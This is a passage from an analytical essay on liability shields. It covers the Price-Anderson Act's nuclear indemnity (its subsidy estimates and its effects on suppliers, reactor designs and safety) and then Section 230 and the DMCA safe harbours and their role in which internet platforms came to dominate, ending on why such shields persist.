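No accident has yet used the second tier, and no fund has been set aside for it. Electricity companies would have to find the money after an accident that might have damaged their whole industry. The same report estimates that the companies it examined could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor, so the current limit is near the bottom of that range. One of the 1970s renewal bills, according to a summary at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, had the federal government guarantee payment if an owner defaulted and let it recover the money by claiming the owner's property and revenue.

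Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the parties can pay out only 15% of it, roughly $2.4 billion, until the court approves a distribution plan or finds that further payments would not interfere with one. The plan must reserve money for people whose illnesses have not yet appeared. The president also sends Congress an estimate of the damage and proposals for paying the rest. The statute's stated aim is now "full and prompt compensation", but it names no source of funds, and Congress would have to vote to provide the money. In the last row of the table, compensation for 71% of the damage would depend on that vote.

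Reactors below 100 megawatts of electrical capacity remain under much the same scheme as in 1957. Power reactors of this size carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on their output and how many people live nearby. The government pays for damage above that, up to a total liability limit of $560 million, the figure Congress picked in 1957. These rules could matter more if small reactors become common. The company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a single policy of up to $74 million would cover all six. Congress made a different concession to slightly larger designs in 2005, so a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors owes one retrospective premium instead of six.

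### Forty more years

The latest extension came in the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act of March 2024, a general spending law. It extended the deadline by forty years, the longest extension so far. The ADVANCE Act, which followed in July, is a separate law about making reactor licensing more efficient (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2021 draft report for the NRC had recommended an extension of only ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the scheme as old plants closed and new designs appeared. The American Nuclear Society wanted at least twenty.

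Congress kept renewing the Act partly because it became cheap for the government. Critics in the 1960s could object to a $500 million federal commitment at every large plant. Since 1982 the visible cost to taxpayers has been close to zero, and the remaining risk is a disaster whose damage exceeds the cap. From 1957 to 2018 the insurers paid about $522 million in claims and expenses on all their nuclear liability policies, including some that the Act did not require.

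The expiry date also mattered less than a sunset clause normally would. Existing plants stayed fully protected during the two lapses, which came when few companies wanted to build new ones. The pressure to renew came partly from the Department of Energy, whose contractors run nuclear weapons sites and laboratories. The Act covers them too, and the government itself pays claims against them, up to a limit of $16.6 billion. Their contracts usually last no more than five years, so they would have lost protection much sooner than a utility. Brown notes that in 1987 a House committee thought expiry would hurt the department most.

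Other arrangements now rely on the Act. American home and business insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them, so a simple repeal would leave many people uninsured against such accidents. The United States also ratified a treaty on nuclear compensation in 2008, and ending the Act without a similar replacement would be inconsistent with it. This legal lock-in is limited, since Congress could still raise the premiums or the cap.

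There is less evidence that legislators wanted something better but felt unable to get it. In the letter accompanying its report *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress that the Act needed "only modest changes". The 2024 law raised the limit for some accidents abroad but left the terms for American power plants unchanged. Earlier deadlines had given victims' advocates bargaining power. The waiver of defences, the promise of further relief and the higher premiums all came with a renewal or soon after one. Congress can still amend the Act at any time, but nothing will oblige it to reconsider the Act until 2065.

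## How far did the indemnity shape the nuclear industry?

Estimates of how much the Price-Anderson cap saves a reactor's owner range from about $600,000 to $60 million a year. Part of the spread is because Congress raised the cap during the period the estimates cover. The rest comes from a misread insurance policy and different guesses about accidents that have never happened in the United States. The Act may also have influenced which companies entered the business, what reactors they built and how carefully they ran them, but those effects are even harder to measure.

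### What the cap is worth

When an accident does more damage than the cap, the cap saves the owner the difference. Otherwise it saves nothing. The yearly subsidy is the average of that saving, weighted by how likely each size of accident is in a given year.

Suppose the cap is $10 billion and a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that exceeds it. If every such accident does $12 billion of damage, the cap saves $2 billion each time, and the subsidy is $20,000 a year. If one in ten of these accidents does $510 billion of damage instead, the average saving rises to $51.8 billion and the subsidy to $518,000 a year, about 26 times as much. An insurer that covers only the first $10 billion would charge the same premium in both cases, so insurance prices can't show which damage estimate is right.

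Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated that the subsidy was $60 million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) before 1982, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. They assumed that damage follows a log-logistic curve, which allows for many small accidents and rare, very large ones. They fitted the curve to what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and to the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident.

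Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found a mistake in this calculation. Their comment, also called *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1998), estimated that the mistake overstated the subsidy by a factor of between four and ten. Insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, as Heyes and Liston-Heyes explain in *Capping Environmental Liability*, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that they paid only for accidents with total damage below that amount. Since the same premium also covers the first $160 million of every larger accident, accidents must be rarer than the original curve implied. The corrected subsidy was about $13.3 million per reactor-year before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

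Even the corrected figures depend mostly on the rarest and most damaging accidents. The NRC scenario behind them gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 1.25 million that an accident does at least $10 billion of damage. At those odds, a $10 billion accident costs only $8,000 a year on average. If the curve fits that scenario, accidents beyond $10 billion would have to average roughly $2 trillion to produce a subsidy of $2.3 million.

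The same method gave an even wider range for a plant in Ontario, where Canadian law capped liability at C$75 million. Heyes and Liston-Heyes kept the insurance premium fixed and assumed a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of the worst accident. The subsidy was C$1.4 million a year if that accident did C$1 billion of damage, and C$208 million if it did C$100 billion.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) used accident risks rather than premiums. It combined an NRC study of those risks at the Surry plant in Virginia with an Energy Department model of a radioactive release near Philadelphia, and counted $5 million for each death and $2.5 million for each injury. It concluded that a $500 billion accident would happen three times in 100 million years, at an average cost of about $600,000 a year. Those figures are inconsistent, because $500 billion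 at those odds comes to only $15,000 a year. But the office warned against treating its result as precise, and calculated that even $6 million a year would add just 1% to the cost of electricity from a new plant.

The last column below assumes a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time. None of the figures adjusts for inflation.

| Year of estimate | Cap assumed | Subsidy per reactor-year | Subsidy per kilowatt-hour |
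|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $560 million | $60 million | 0.76¢ |
| 1990 | $7 billion | $22 million | 0.28¢ |
| 1998 (corrected) | $560 million | $13.3 million | 0.17¢ |
| 1998 (corrected) | $7 billion | $2.3 million | 0.03¢ |
| 2008 | $10 billion | $0.6 million | 0.01¢ |

Heyes later called both academic estimates, including his own, unreliable at best, because they assume that insurers knew the true odds of a catastrophe when they set premiums (*Regulation* magazine, 2002). He described the real situation as "symmetric ignorance". Dubin and Rothwell had already found evidence for this in *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987), where they calculated that premiums implied a risk of a serious accident at least thirty times the NRC's figure. They also noted that insurers had refunded 37% of the 1973 premiums ten years later, so the original price was a poor guide to expected losses.

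Heyes guessed that the true subsidy was between 0.5¢ and 30¢ per kilowatt-hour. The top of that range is hard to believe, since it would mean about $2.4 billion per reactor every year. The article also converts the corrected estimate of $2.3 million a year to 2¢ or 3¢ per kilowatt-hour, but the right figure is closer to 0.03¢. If the wider range contains the same hundredfold error, it should run from about $400,000 to $24 million per reactor each year, which would cover all the estimates made for the higher caps.

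These calculations compare the Act with a law that would make owners insure against every possible loss, which ordinary liability would not do. Without the Act, an owner would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its assets. An owner with $10 billion in assets and a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of such an accident would expect to lose about $100,000 a year. Compared with ordinary liability, then, the shield is worth less to the owner than most of the estimates suggest. Rothwell (2002), in *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?*, concluded that there had been "no direct subsidy", according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights.

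### Could the industry have started without it?

The Act could have been important even if the expected loss was small, because a company might refuse to take even a tiny chance of ruin. The Canadian calculation assumes that insurers would sell extra cover at a fair price plus overheads, but American insurers in 1957 would not sell more than about $60 million at any price.

Companies' statements before the law passed varied more than their later testimony suggests. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, traces the request for government cover to Francis McCune, a General Electric manager, in 1954. But the following year the president of Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, told Congress that the lack of insurance would not delay its first reactor. The company was large enough to take substantial risks, and it expected insurers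 to find a solution in the three or four years before the plant started.

When the AEC asked companies for their views, General Electric and Commonwealth Edison wanted government help, while Westinghouse, Detroit Edison, Yankee Atomic and Consolidated Edison were willing to wait for insurers. In January 1956 a panel advising Congress called a federal insurance programme a threat to private nuclear enterprise. It thought the industry had two or three years before a shortage of cover could stop anything. But within weeks Detroit Edison's Walker Cisler told Congress that catastrophe cover was an absolute necessity. Philip Sporn of American Gas and Electric explained that waiting might not work, because insurers needed experience with reactors before they would offer more cover, and companies would not operate reactors without it.

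This record suggests that some large companies would have begun building reactors without a federal promise of indemnity, but it doesn't show that they would have operated them. The Act was also not enough by itself, because private companies still thought reactors were too expensive after it passed, according to EBSCO.

The government also subsidized nuclear power in other ways. Earth Track, a group critical of energy subsidies, puts the older subsidies at more than 7¢ per kilowatt-hour, about 140% of the average wholesale price of electricity from 1960 to 2008. Even the highest estimate of the liability cap's value would be a minor part of that total. Critics can still argue that the cap mattered more than its cash value suggests. *Nuclear Power as Taxpayer Patronage*, published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, for example, ranks protection from accident and waste costs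 among the subsidies most important to the industry's viability.

The lack of insurance is now a weaker argument for the indemnity. Koplow points out in *Nuclear Power*, a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that owners can buy far more cover for their own losses than the industry says is available for harm to the public. The clean-up cover that the NRC requires at each site is about twice what a plant carries for harm to the public. All the sites get this cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders (*Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*). Owners evidently can pool large risks among themselves when a regulator requires it.

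### What channelling did for suppliers

Suppliers made the most believable threat to withdraw in 1957, and they still say they need channelling. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents federal nuclear contractors, wrote that suppliers would be "extremely reluctant" to work for the Energy Department without the Act, though its members have an interest in saying so.

India provides a better test, because it offered the same international suppliers weaker protection. Its 2010 liability law made the operator pay victims but gave the operator broad rights to recover the money from suppliers. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian diplomat quoted by DW, says legal barriers then kept American and French companies out and left India dependent on Russia. Under India's 2025 nuclear law, an operator can recover from a supplier only under a contract or for intentional misconduct,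 as *Opening the Door to Nuclear Investment* (2026) explains. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes this change as perhaps the law's most significant effect.

Channelling therefore seems to affect which companies will sell reactors, but the size of the effect is unclear from India's experience. Russian suppliers worked there under the 2010 law. India also restricted private companies' role in nuclear power, and World Nuclear News' *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process* identifies this as another obstacle. If American and French companies now sign contracts, the case for channelling will be much stronger.

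Indian critics object that the new law protects foreign companies from the consequences of bad designs and substandard parts. In theory, an operator can demand warranties from its suppliers, since it wants equipment that won't destroy its plant. But an operator whose liability is limited has no financial reason to pay a supplier extra to prevent damage that neither would have to cover.

### Did it favour light-water reactors?

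Most power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the core and slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other early designs used gas as a coolant, or used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. If the indemnity helped light water become the standard design, that would be a clear case of structural lock-in, since a utility can't change the design of a reactor it has already built.

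The Act did favour large reactors slightly. Because the liability cap is fixed, a bigger reactor spreads the same maximum liability over more electricity. Since 1975 each large reactor has also owed the same retrospective premium, so two 500-megawatt reactors owe twice as much as one 1,000-megawatt reactor. But even if an accident somewhere in the country triggered the full $166 million premium once a century, the average cost would be $1.7 million a year per reactor. On the Congressional Budget Office's figures, that is about 0.3% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

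The best-known explanation for light water's success is that the US Navy gave it an early lead by developing it for submarines, which has little to do with liability. The economist Robin Cowan made this argument in a 1990 study of technological lock-in. Companies learn from each reactor they build how to make the next one cheaper and more reliable, so an early lead tends to grow. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was too far ahead for them to catch up, though Cowan thought it was probably inferior. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* follows this account and adds that gas-cooled reactors had looked likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

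The dates support Cowan. The Navy launched its first nuclear submarine, which had a light-water reactor, in 1954, three years before Price-Anderson. Comparisons between countries also support Cowan. Canada and Britain both capped liability, but Canada built heavy-water reactors and Britain built mostly gas-cooled ones, so a cap is evidently compatible with any of the main designs.

The indemnity therefore explains very little about the type of reactor the industry adopted. It may have increased the number of plants, and so sped up the learning that entrenched light-water reactors, but it would have done the same for whichever design was ahead in 1957. Its effect on small reactors could be larger. NuScale's design falls below the threshold for retrospective premiums, but one design doesn't show that designs cluster below it, and engineers have many other reasons to choose a size.

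### Did owners take less care?

A cap on liability weakens the owner's reason to prevent a large accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Heyes and Liston-Heyes point out that once the damage exceeds the cap, liability also gives the owner no reason to stop the accident from getting worse.

Nobody has measured how much this matters. Heyes reported in *Regulation* that there was little or no hard evidence. In a Canadian lawsuit over that country's cap, the economist Ralph Winter testified that the cap must make accidents more likely, but admitted he could not say whether the increase was 13% or 35%. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that indemnifying its own contractors supports safety. But it can also fine those contractors for safety violations, so we could not use their safety record to isolate the effect of the indemnity.

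An owner has strong reasons to avoid an accident in any case. After Three Mile Island, the utility arranged $412 million of credit to buy replacement power, and state regulators refused to let it charge customers for the interest. It also could not earn a return on the site's undamaged reactor until that reactor restarted in October 1985. But these losses are far smaller than the harm a worst-case accident could do to the public. The 2011 Fukushima accident caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

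Pooled liability gives each owner a stake in how safely the others operate, as defenders of the Act argue, but it also reduces the penalty for causing an accident. The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same retrospective premium as everyone else, which today is about 1% of the pool. An owner who paid to check on other plants would likewise receive only about 1% of the savings in premiums, so pooling leads to oversight only if owners share the cost of checking.

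In 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. But pooled liability is unlikely to have been the main reason. The premiums had existed since 1975 without prompting anything similar, and they could cost an owner at most $5 million per reactor. Owners also had good reason to fear the rules that regulators would impose on all of them after another utility's accident. The NRC's response to Three Mile Island cost more than the premiums could. In Dubin and Rothwell's model, the first utilities to comply with just one set of the new safety requirements would spend $17 million each.

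Insurers did oversee plant safety, but they gave owners only a modest financial incentive to improve it. By 1987 they were adjusting each plant's premium for its safety record, including radiation exposure, significant incidents and the condition of the containment building. The best plants paid 20% less and the worst 30% more, a difference of about $400,000 a year on an average premium of $800,000. Insurers had also relied on government regulation from the beginning. Mazuzan and Walker recount that insurance executives told the AEC in 1955 that strict safety standards had to be a condition of every licence. That reliance is a problem for critics such as AIER (2026), a free-market institute that wants to repeal Price-Anderson to "privatize safety and insurance regulation".

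Larger risk-based charges might work better. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required utilities to install safety equipment but set no common deadline. Dubin and Rothwell modelled when a profit-seeking utility would install it, assuming that the equipment would cut the chance of an accident by a tenth and that its price would fall as other utilities bought it.

| Maximum retrospective premium | Discount for installing the equipment | Delay before installation |
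|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | 3.81 years |
| $65 million | None | 3.58 years |
| $65 million | 30% | 1.65 years |

These results come from assumed costs and probabilities, not observed behaviour. They suggest that how premiums vary between plants matters more than their size. A Senate bill in the mid-1980s would have let the NRC charge lower premiums for less hazardous plants. In 1988 Congress instead raised the premium to $63 million for every large reactor. In this model, that would have brought the equipment forward by less than three months.

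## Did the internet shields decide which platforms won?

*The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) reports that seven of the world's ten biggest companies in 2019 operated in digital markets. Five were American (Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Google's parent company, Alphabet), two were Chinese (Alibaba and Tencent), and none was European. By then American companies had operated under Section 230 and the DMCA for two decades. The shields may have helped American companies beat foreign rivals and large services beat small ones.

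### Chander's argument

The law professor Anupam Chander argues in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that American law made the rise of Silicon Valley's internet companies possible, while stricter law elsewhere held back their competitors. Chander attributes the American advantage to shields against liability for what users post, flexible copyright law and weak privacy law. He calls the result a "cobbled industrial policy" because Congress, the courts and the Clinton administration each contributed without following a single plan.

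The argument depends mainly on investors. Chander imagines a venture capital firm in 2005 deciding whether to rescue a money-losing start-up whose millions of users share text, photos and videos. If a court could hold the start-up responsible for all of that material, a $100 million investment might end up with the plaintiffs and their lawyers. Investors had some reason to worry. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) reports that record companies sued the venture investors behind the music-sharing service Napster, and that the investors settled in 2006 and 2007 for more than $100 million, by one estimate.

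Chander's clearest examples of stricter law come from Asia. In 2009, South Korea's Supreme Court held four web portals, including Naver and Daum, liable for defamatory posts about one person. The court said portals had to remove plainly defamatory posts even if the victim had not complained. The largest award was only 10 million won, a few thousand dollars, but a portal with millions of users could face many such claims. Google and Yahoo feared that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal, so they kept their search servers outside Japan, which would have been harder for a small Japanese start-up.

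Chander, whose research Google supported, doesn't claim to have found a formula that would work everywhere. He also acknowledges that the innovation hurt other people, including those who lost privacy or could not sue over harmful posts.

### Other explanations

Even if Chander is right about American law as a whole, the liability shields may have played only a minor part. Google's search engine works by copying the web, so its main legal risk was copyright. American courts protected it largely through fair use, an older doctrine separate from Section 230 and the DMCA. Weak privacy law may have mattered more to Facebook than either shield. Chander explains that these companies earned money from advertising aimed at individual users and could try out new uses of personal data without asking a regulator first.

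Other explanations for Silicon Valley's success have little to do with liability or privacy. Stone (2021), in *The Legal and Institutional Foundations of Silicon Valley's Technological Innovation*, reviews research that credits the region's business culture and its close ties with universities. Other scholars point to California's ban on agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Chander replies that such accounts explain why Silicon Valley did better than other parts of the United States, but not why other countries failed to produce the same kind of company. But countries also differ in their universities, labour laws and supply of venture capital, so this reply does not rule those explanations out.

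American start-ups also had a larger market within easy reach. They could serve hundreds of millions of people in one language, whereas European start-ups had to cross national borders and translate their services. Alibaba and Tencent had a huge home market too, and China blocked several of their American competitors. They grew under heavy censorship and without anything like Section 230, so a platform evidently doesn't need broad immunity to become very large.

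The shields also can't explain which American companies won, because they protected the losers too. MySpace won an important Section 230 case in 2008 and then lost most of its users to Facebook. Network effects probably explain more. People join the social network their friends already use, so a service that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Mergers then removed some possible challengers. Google bought YouTube in 2006, and Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. American regulators allowed all three deals.

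### Europe as a test

A comparison with Europe is a rough test of how much Section 230 helped American platforms. The EU's safe harbours protect hosts much less than Section 230 does against defamation claims, but nearly as well as the DMCA does against copyright claims. So if Section 230 was decisive, American companies should have their greatest lead in services where users write about each other, and a smaller one in video, where copyright is the main legal risk.

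YouTube leads in video about as clearly as Facebook and Instagram lead in social networking. American companies also dominate phone operating systems and office software, where users' posts hardly matter. So their advantage seems to come mostly from something broader than Section 230, though the immunity could have added to it.

The same American platforms also lead inside Europe, where European rules apply to them. Foreign platforms can invoke Section 230 when they are sued in the United States, as the Chinese-owned TikTok did in *Anderson*. A European start-up could therefore have had the same protection for its American business, and lacked it only at home in its first years, when it was most likely to fail.

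Netlog, a Belgian social network, is an example of how liability rules might have affected which platforms won. A Belgian copyright society asked a court to make Netlog filter everything its users uploaded. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the demand in February 2012, about two weeks after Facebook filed to go public. Chander thinks such rulings came nearly a decade too late. But it's hard to know whether the lawsuit held Netlog back or Facebook would have beaten it anyway. In South Korea, Naver remained a leading search engine despite the country's strict rules, which suggests that such rules didn't always decide the outcome.

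Comparing the United States with Europe can cast doubt on the claim that Section 230 was decisive, but it can't show how much the immunity contributed. The two also differ in language, capital markets, privacy law and much else, and there are few other regions to compare them with.

### What happened to investment

A better test would compare similar companies before and after a change in the law. Lerner and Rafert did this for a copyright ruling. The cable company Cablevision had designed a video recorder that kept customers' recordings on the company's servers instead of in a box at home. Television and film companies sued, and a trial court ruled for them in 2007. The Second Circuit reversed it in August 2008. The ruling mattered to cloud computing companies because many of them also stored copies their customers had made.

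Lerner and Rafert collected data on venture investments in 243 cloud companies. After the ruling, these companies' share of all venture investment in information technology rose about 2.6 percentage points more in the United States than in the EU. Lerner and Rafert estimate that the ruling brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years, depending on the method.

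Several checks suggest that the ruling had some effect. Investment in a much larger group of internet companies did not show the same rise. Among cloud companies, the increase was clear for those that rented out storage and computing power, but not for those that sold ready-made software, which were less exposed to copyright claims. The increase was also larger in the three states where the Second Circuit's decisions are binding. The shares of 25 listed cloud companies beat the market by more than 1% around the day of the ruling.

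The size of the effect is much less certain. These are the averages before any statistical adjustment:

| Venture investment in cloud companies, per quarter | Early 2006 to mid-2008 | Mid-2008 to end of 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $131.0 million | $184.7 million | +41% |
| European Union | $7.0 million | $8.9 million | +27% |

If American investment had grown by 27%, as Europe's did, it would have reached about $166 million a quarter. Actual investment exceeded that by about $180 million over the whole period, only a quarter of the lowest published estimate. The highest estimate implies that without the ruling, American investment would have fallen to less than half its earlier level. The financial crisis makes some fall plausible, but European cloud investment rose during the same months. The European figures are also so small that a few deals could change the result.

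Lerner and Rafert also studied rulings against online video recorders in France and Germany, and found that investment there fell relative to the rest of the EU. This part of the study is weak because their data show no venture investment in French cloud companies in the three years before the French ruling, and a little afterwards. The estimated loss of $16 million over two years is therefore the growth France might have had if it had kept up with its neighbours.

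The table also bears on Chander's argument. American cloud companies received about 19 times as much venture capital as European ones before the Cablevision ruling and about 21 times as much afterwards. Even if the ruling caused the whole change, it explains little of the gap. Earlier legal differences might explain more, but so might the greater supply of venture capital in the United States.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, helped pay for this research. Its members included Google, Microsoft and Red Hat when Lerner published a first version, according to IP-Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011). Opponents of the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill then before Congress, put that version in a lobbying packet, Protect Innovation's *The Economics of SOPA and PROTECT IP*. The packet also included a survey of investors,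 Booz & Company's *The Impact of U.S. Internet Copyright Regulations on Early-Stage Investment*. Such surveys are weaker evidence than data on actual deals, because investors who dislike a proposed rule have reason to exaggerate their response to it.

Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of Section 230. The law took effect nationwide at once, before most of the companies it now protects existed, so there is no natural comparison group. FOSTA changed the rule for some claims, but the seizure of Backpage a few days earlier makes its effect hard to isolate.

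Research on medical devices suggests that liability doesn't always discourage innovation. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) cites two studies by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo. One found that laws reducing doctors' liability probably led to fewer patents for medical instruments, perhaps because doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment. The other found that greater liability risk for medical implants reduced innovation by the companies that make them. Liability for online platforms might likewise discourage new services while creating demand for better moderation tools.

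### What the economic models assume

Economists have only recently begun to formally model platform liability. Their results depend heavily on who causes the harm and whether that person can pay for it.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) studies a platform that connects users with firms, some of them harmful. If the harmful firms can pay for all the damage they do, suing them is enough and the platform need not be liable. If they are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay, platform liability can help. Suppose a seller with $200 in assets does $1,000 of harm. The victim can't recover the other $800 from the seller, but a platform that owed it would have a reason to inspect sellers or charge them higher fees. Whether platform liability is worthwhile depends partly on how much users already consider the risk when deciding whether to use the platform.

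Online wrongdoers are often judgment-proof because their victims can't identify them, as Kenneth Zeran found. Hua and Spier's model therefore supports some platform liability in cases like his, but that doesn't mean a platform should pay for everything its users do.

Jeon and colleagues consider copies of original products, such as imitation designer goods, and find that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation, depending on how many shoppers leave when copies are removed. In their model, a liable platform removes more of the copies. The original makers then earn more per customer, but shoppers who liked the cheap copies may leave. If profit per customer rises by 20% and the number of customers falls by 10%, the original makers earn 8% more and have a stronger reason to develop new products. If a quarter of the customers leave, the makers earn 10% less and have a weaker one.

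Two assumptions limit what this model can show. In the model, buyers know they are getting a copy and suffer no harm from it, so the results don't carry over to unsafe goods or defamation. The model also has only one platform, so it can't show whether liability would help a start-up replace that platform.

Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, draw on this literature to argue that economics doesn't justify a broad immunity. They point out that many wrongdoers can't pay, that platforms often profit from the activity that causes harm, and that platforms can now detect much of it automatically. They admit that the models do little to account for lawmakers' main fear, that liability would discourage new services. But they think this fear justifies choosing negligence over strict liability, or limiting damages, rather than removing liability altogether.

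Their case is stronger for today's platforms than for those of 1996. Prodigy could screen for offensive words, but not for false accusations. A court applying a negligence rule might have considered this, though a small company would still have had to pay lawyers to make the argument.

### Start-ups and giants

Lawmakers who want to weaken the shields often hope to reduce the power of the largest platforms. Matt Perault, writing for Competition Policy International (2021), argues that many of their proposals would increase that power by making it harder for start-ups to compete. Lefouili and Madio agree that strict rules can protect established companies from competition, but add that lenient rules may have helped the same companies grow.

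An example shows how both can be true. Suppose two services each earn $10 a year per user. The small one has 2 million users and the large one has 200 million. On average, each user's posts cause $1 of harm a year. A moderation system costs either company $10 million a year and prevents half the harm.

| Rule | Small service pays | Large service pays | Harm that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Nothing | Nothing | $202 million |
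| Duty to run the system, no damages | $10 million (50% of revenue) | $10 million (0.5% of revenue) | $101 million |
| Strict liability | $2 million (10% of revenue) | $110 million (5.5% of revenue) | Nothing |

Under immunity, users and others bear $200 million of harm from the large service, which has no legal reason to reduce that figure as it grows. A duty to run the moderation system would halve the harm but would probably put the small service out of business. Under strict liability, the small service would pay damages rather than buy the system, because the system would cost more than it saved. The large service would buy it, because spending $10 million would prevent $100 million of harm.

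A company can also decline a safe harbour's conditions and accept ordinary liability. In this example, the small service would rather pay $2 million in damages than $10 million for the system. The conditions become hard to decline when damages far exceed the harm, as they can in American copyright law. Legal fees have a similar effect. A small company may pay nearly as much as a large one to defend the same kind of case, and Veoh went bankrupt even though it won in court.

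Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies from the most expensive duties, as the EU does in the Digital Services Act. If the law in the example required only the large service to run the system, victims would bear $102 million of harm instead of $101 million, but the small service would save ten times the difference. An exemption works less well if a small service attracts unusually harmful users, perhaps because larger services have banned them.

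The example exaggerates the advantage of size in one way, because not all moderation costs are fixed. A service with more posts needs more people to review them. Smaller companies can also buy some tools instead of building them. Lefouili and Madio mention Audible Magic, which sells several platforms software that recognises copyrighted music and video. But large platforms have more data to train their own systems on and can spread the cost of any mistake over more revenue.

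Under strict liability, a small company may have one competitive advantage over a richer rival, because it is more likely to be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages it owes. That advantage would come at the expense of its victims.

Liability could also change how large platforms do business. A marketplace that was liable for unsafe goods might make sellers use its warehouses, where it could inspect the products, or replace some sellers by selling the products itself. Lefouili and Madio warn that this could give a company like Amazon more power over the sellers who depend on it. They also suggest that social networks might collect more personal data to identify users who break the law.

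These predictions come from theory, and little direct evidence shows whether a change in liability has made an online market more or less concentrated. Lefouili and Madio's closest comparison is the GDPR, which some studies suggest strengthened large technology companies. But privacy rules impose different costs, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what would happen if Congress narrowed Section 230.

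If the shields helped today's largest platforms grow, repealing them now would probably not reverse the effect, because a new competitor would face the same legal risks with fewer users, less data and less money. This would be structural lock-in, though network effects and past mergers could have produced much of it without any shield.

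## Why do early shields last, and what has ended them?

Section 230, the DMCA safe harbours, the EU exemptions and Price-Anderson have been in force for a combined total of about 150 years. No legislature has yet removed one without replacing it with something similar. One possible explanation is path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on earlier choices as well as on present conditions. Economists use the idea to explain why a technology can survive after a better one appears.

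Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models how a market can settle on the worse of two technologies. In one of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*, each technology is worth more to a new user when more people have already adopted it.

| Previous adopters of the technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
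| Value of technology A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of technology B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first user picks A, because A is worth 10 and B is worth 4. Everyone after that also picks A, because B is still worth only 4 when nobody has adopted it. If they had all picked B, everyone after the first thirty or so would have been better off.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that real markets can often avoid this trap. A company that owned B could sell it below cost until enough people used it, then raise the price. But Pierson (2000) points out in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that this remedy is mostly missing in politics. Nobody can patent a better liability rule or raise venture capital for it. A politician who changes the law also faces the drawbacks now, while most of the benefit arrives after the next election.

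### What makes a shield hard to remove

Courts can widen a shield without new legislation. Hathaway argues in *Path Dependence in the Law* that because judges follow earlier decisions, each ruling makes another of the same kind more likely, and the order in which cases arrive can shape the rule. Section 230 fits this pattern well, since appeals courts applied the reasoning of *Zeran*, an early ruling, to later claims that had little to do with defamation. *The Path Dependence of the Law* adds that precedent may keep judges from noticing new conditions, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has less need to justify the result.

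Appeals court precedent is fairly weak protection for early rules, though, because the Supreme Court does not have to follow it. In *Cox* it discarded much of the copyright liability that lower courts had developed over three decades.

An immunity also prevents courts from working out the rules that would replace it. A judge who dismisses a case under Section 230 at the outset never decides what a careful platform would have done. So after thirty years there are few decisions on how quickly a host should remove a libel or how it should protect children, and a legislator who proposes repeal can't tell companies what their duties would be. The immunity thus helps prolong the legal uncertainty that was part of the case for it in 1996. Safe harbours cause less of this problem, because a host has to show that it met the conditions, and courts then examine what it knew and did.

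Companies meanwhile build businesses that depend on the rule. A review site that can leave up an angry review without checking it needs far fewer staff than one that must investigate every complaint. Such companies also have more reason to lobby than the people who bear the cost. Suppose a shield saves four companies $25 million each a year and costs ten million people $10 each. Each side has $100 million at stake, but a company would gladly spend $1 million on lobbyists, while few people would give up an afternoon to save $10. Pierson notes that a law resembles a public good for those it benefits, since they gain from it whether or not they helped pass it. This discourages organising much more among ten million people than among four companies.

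Shields also last because statutes are hard to change. An American bill normally needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president, and in practice the support of 60 of the 100 senators. Opponents of a shield must agree on a replacement, and critics of Section 230 disagree about whether platforms should remove more content or less.

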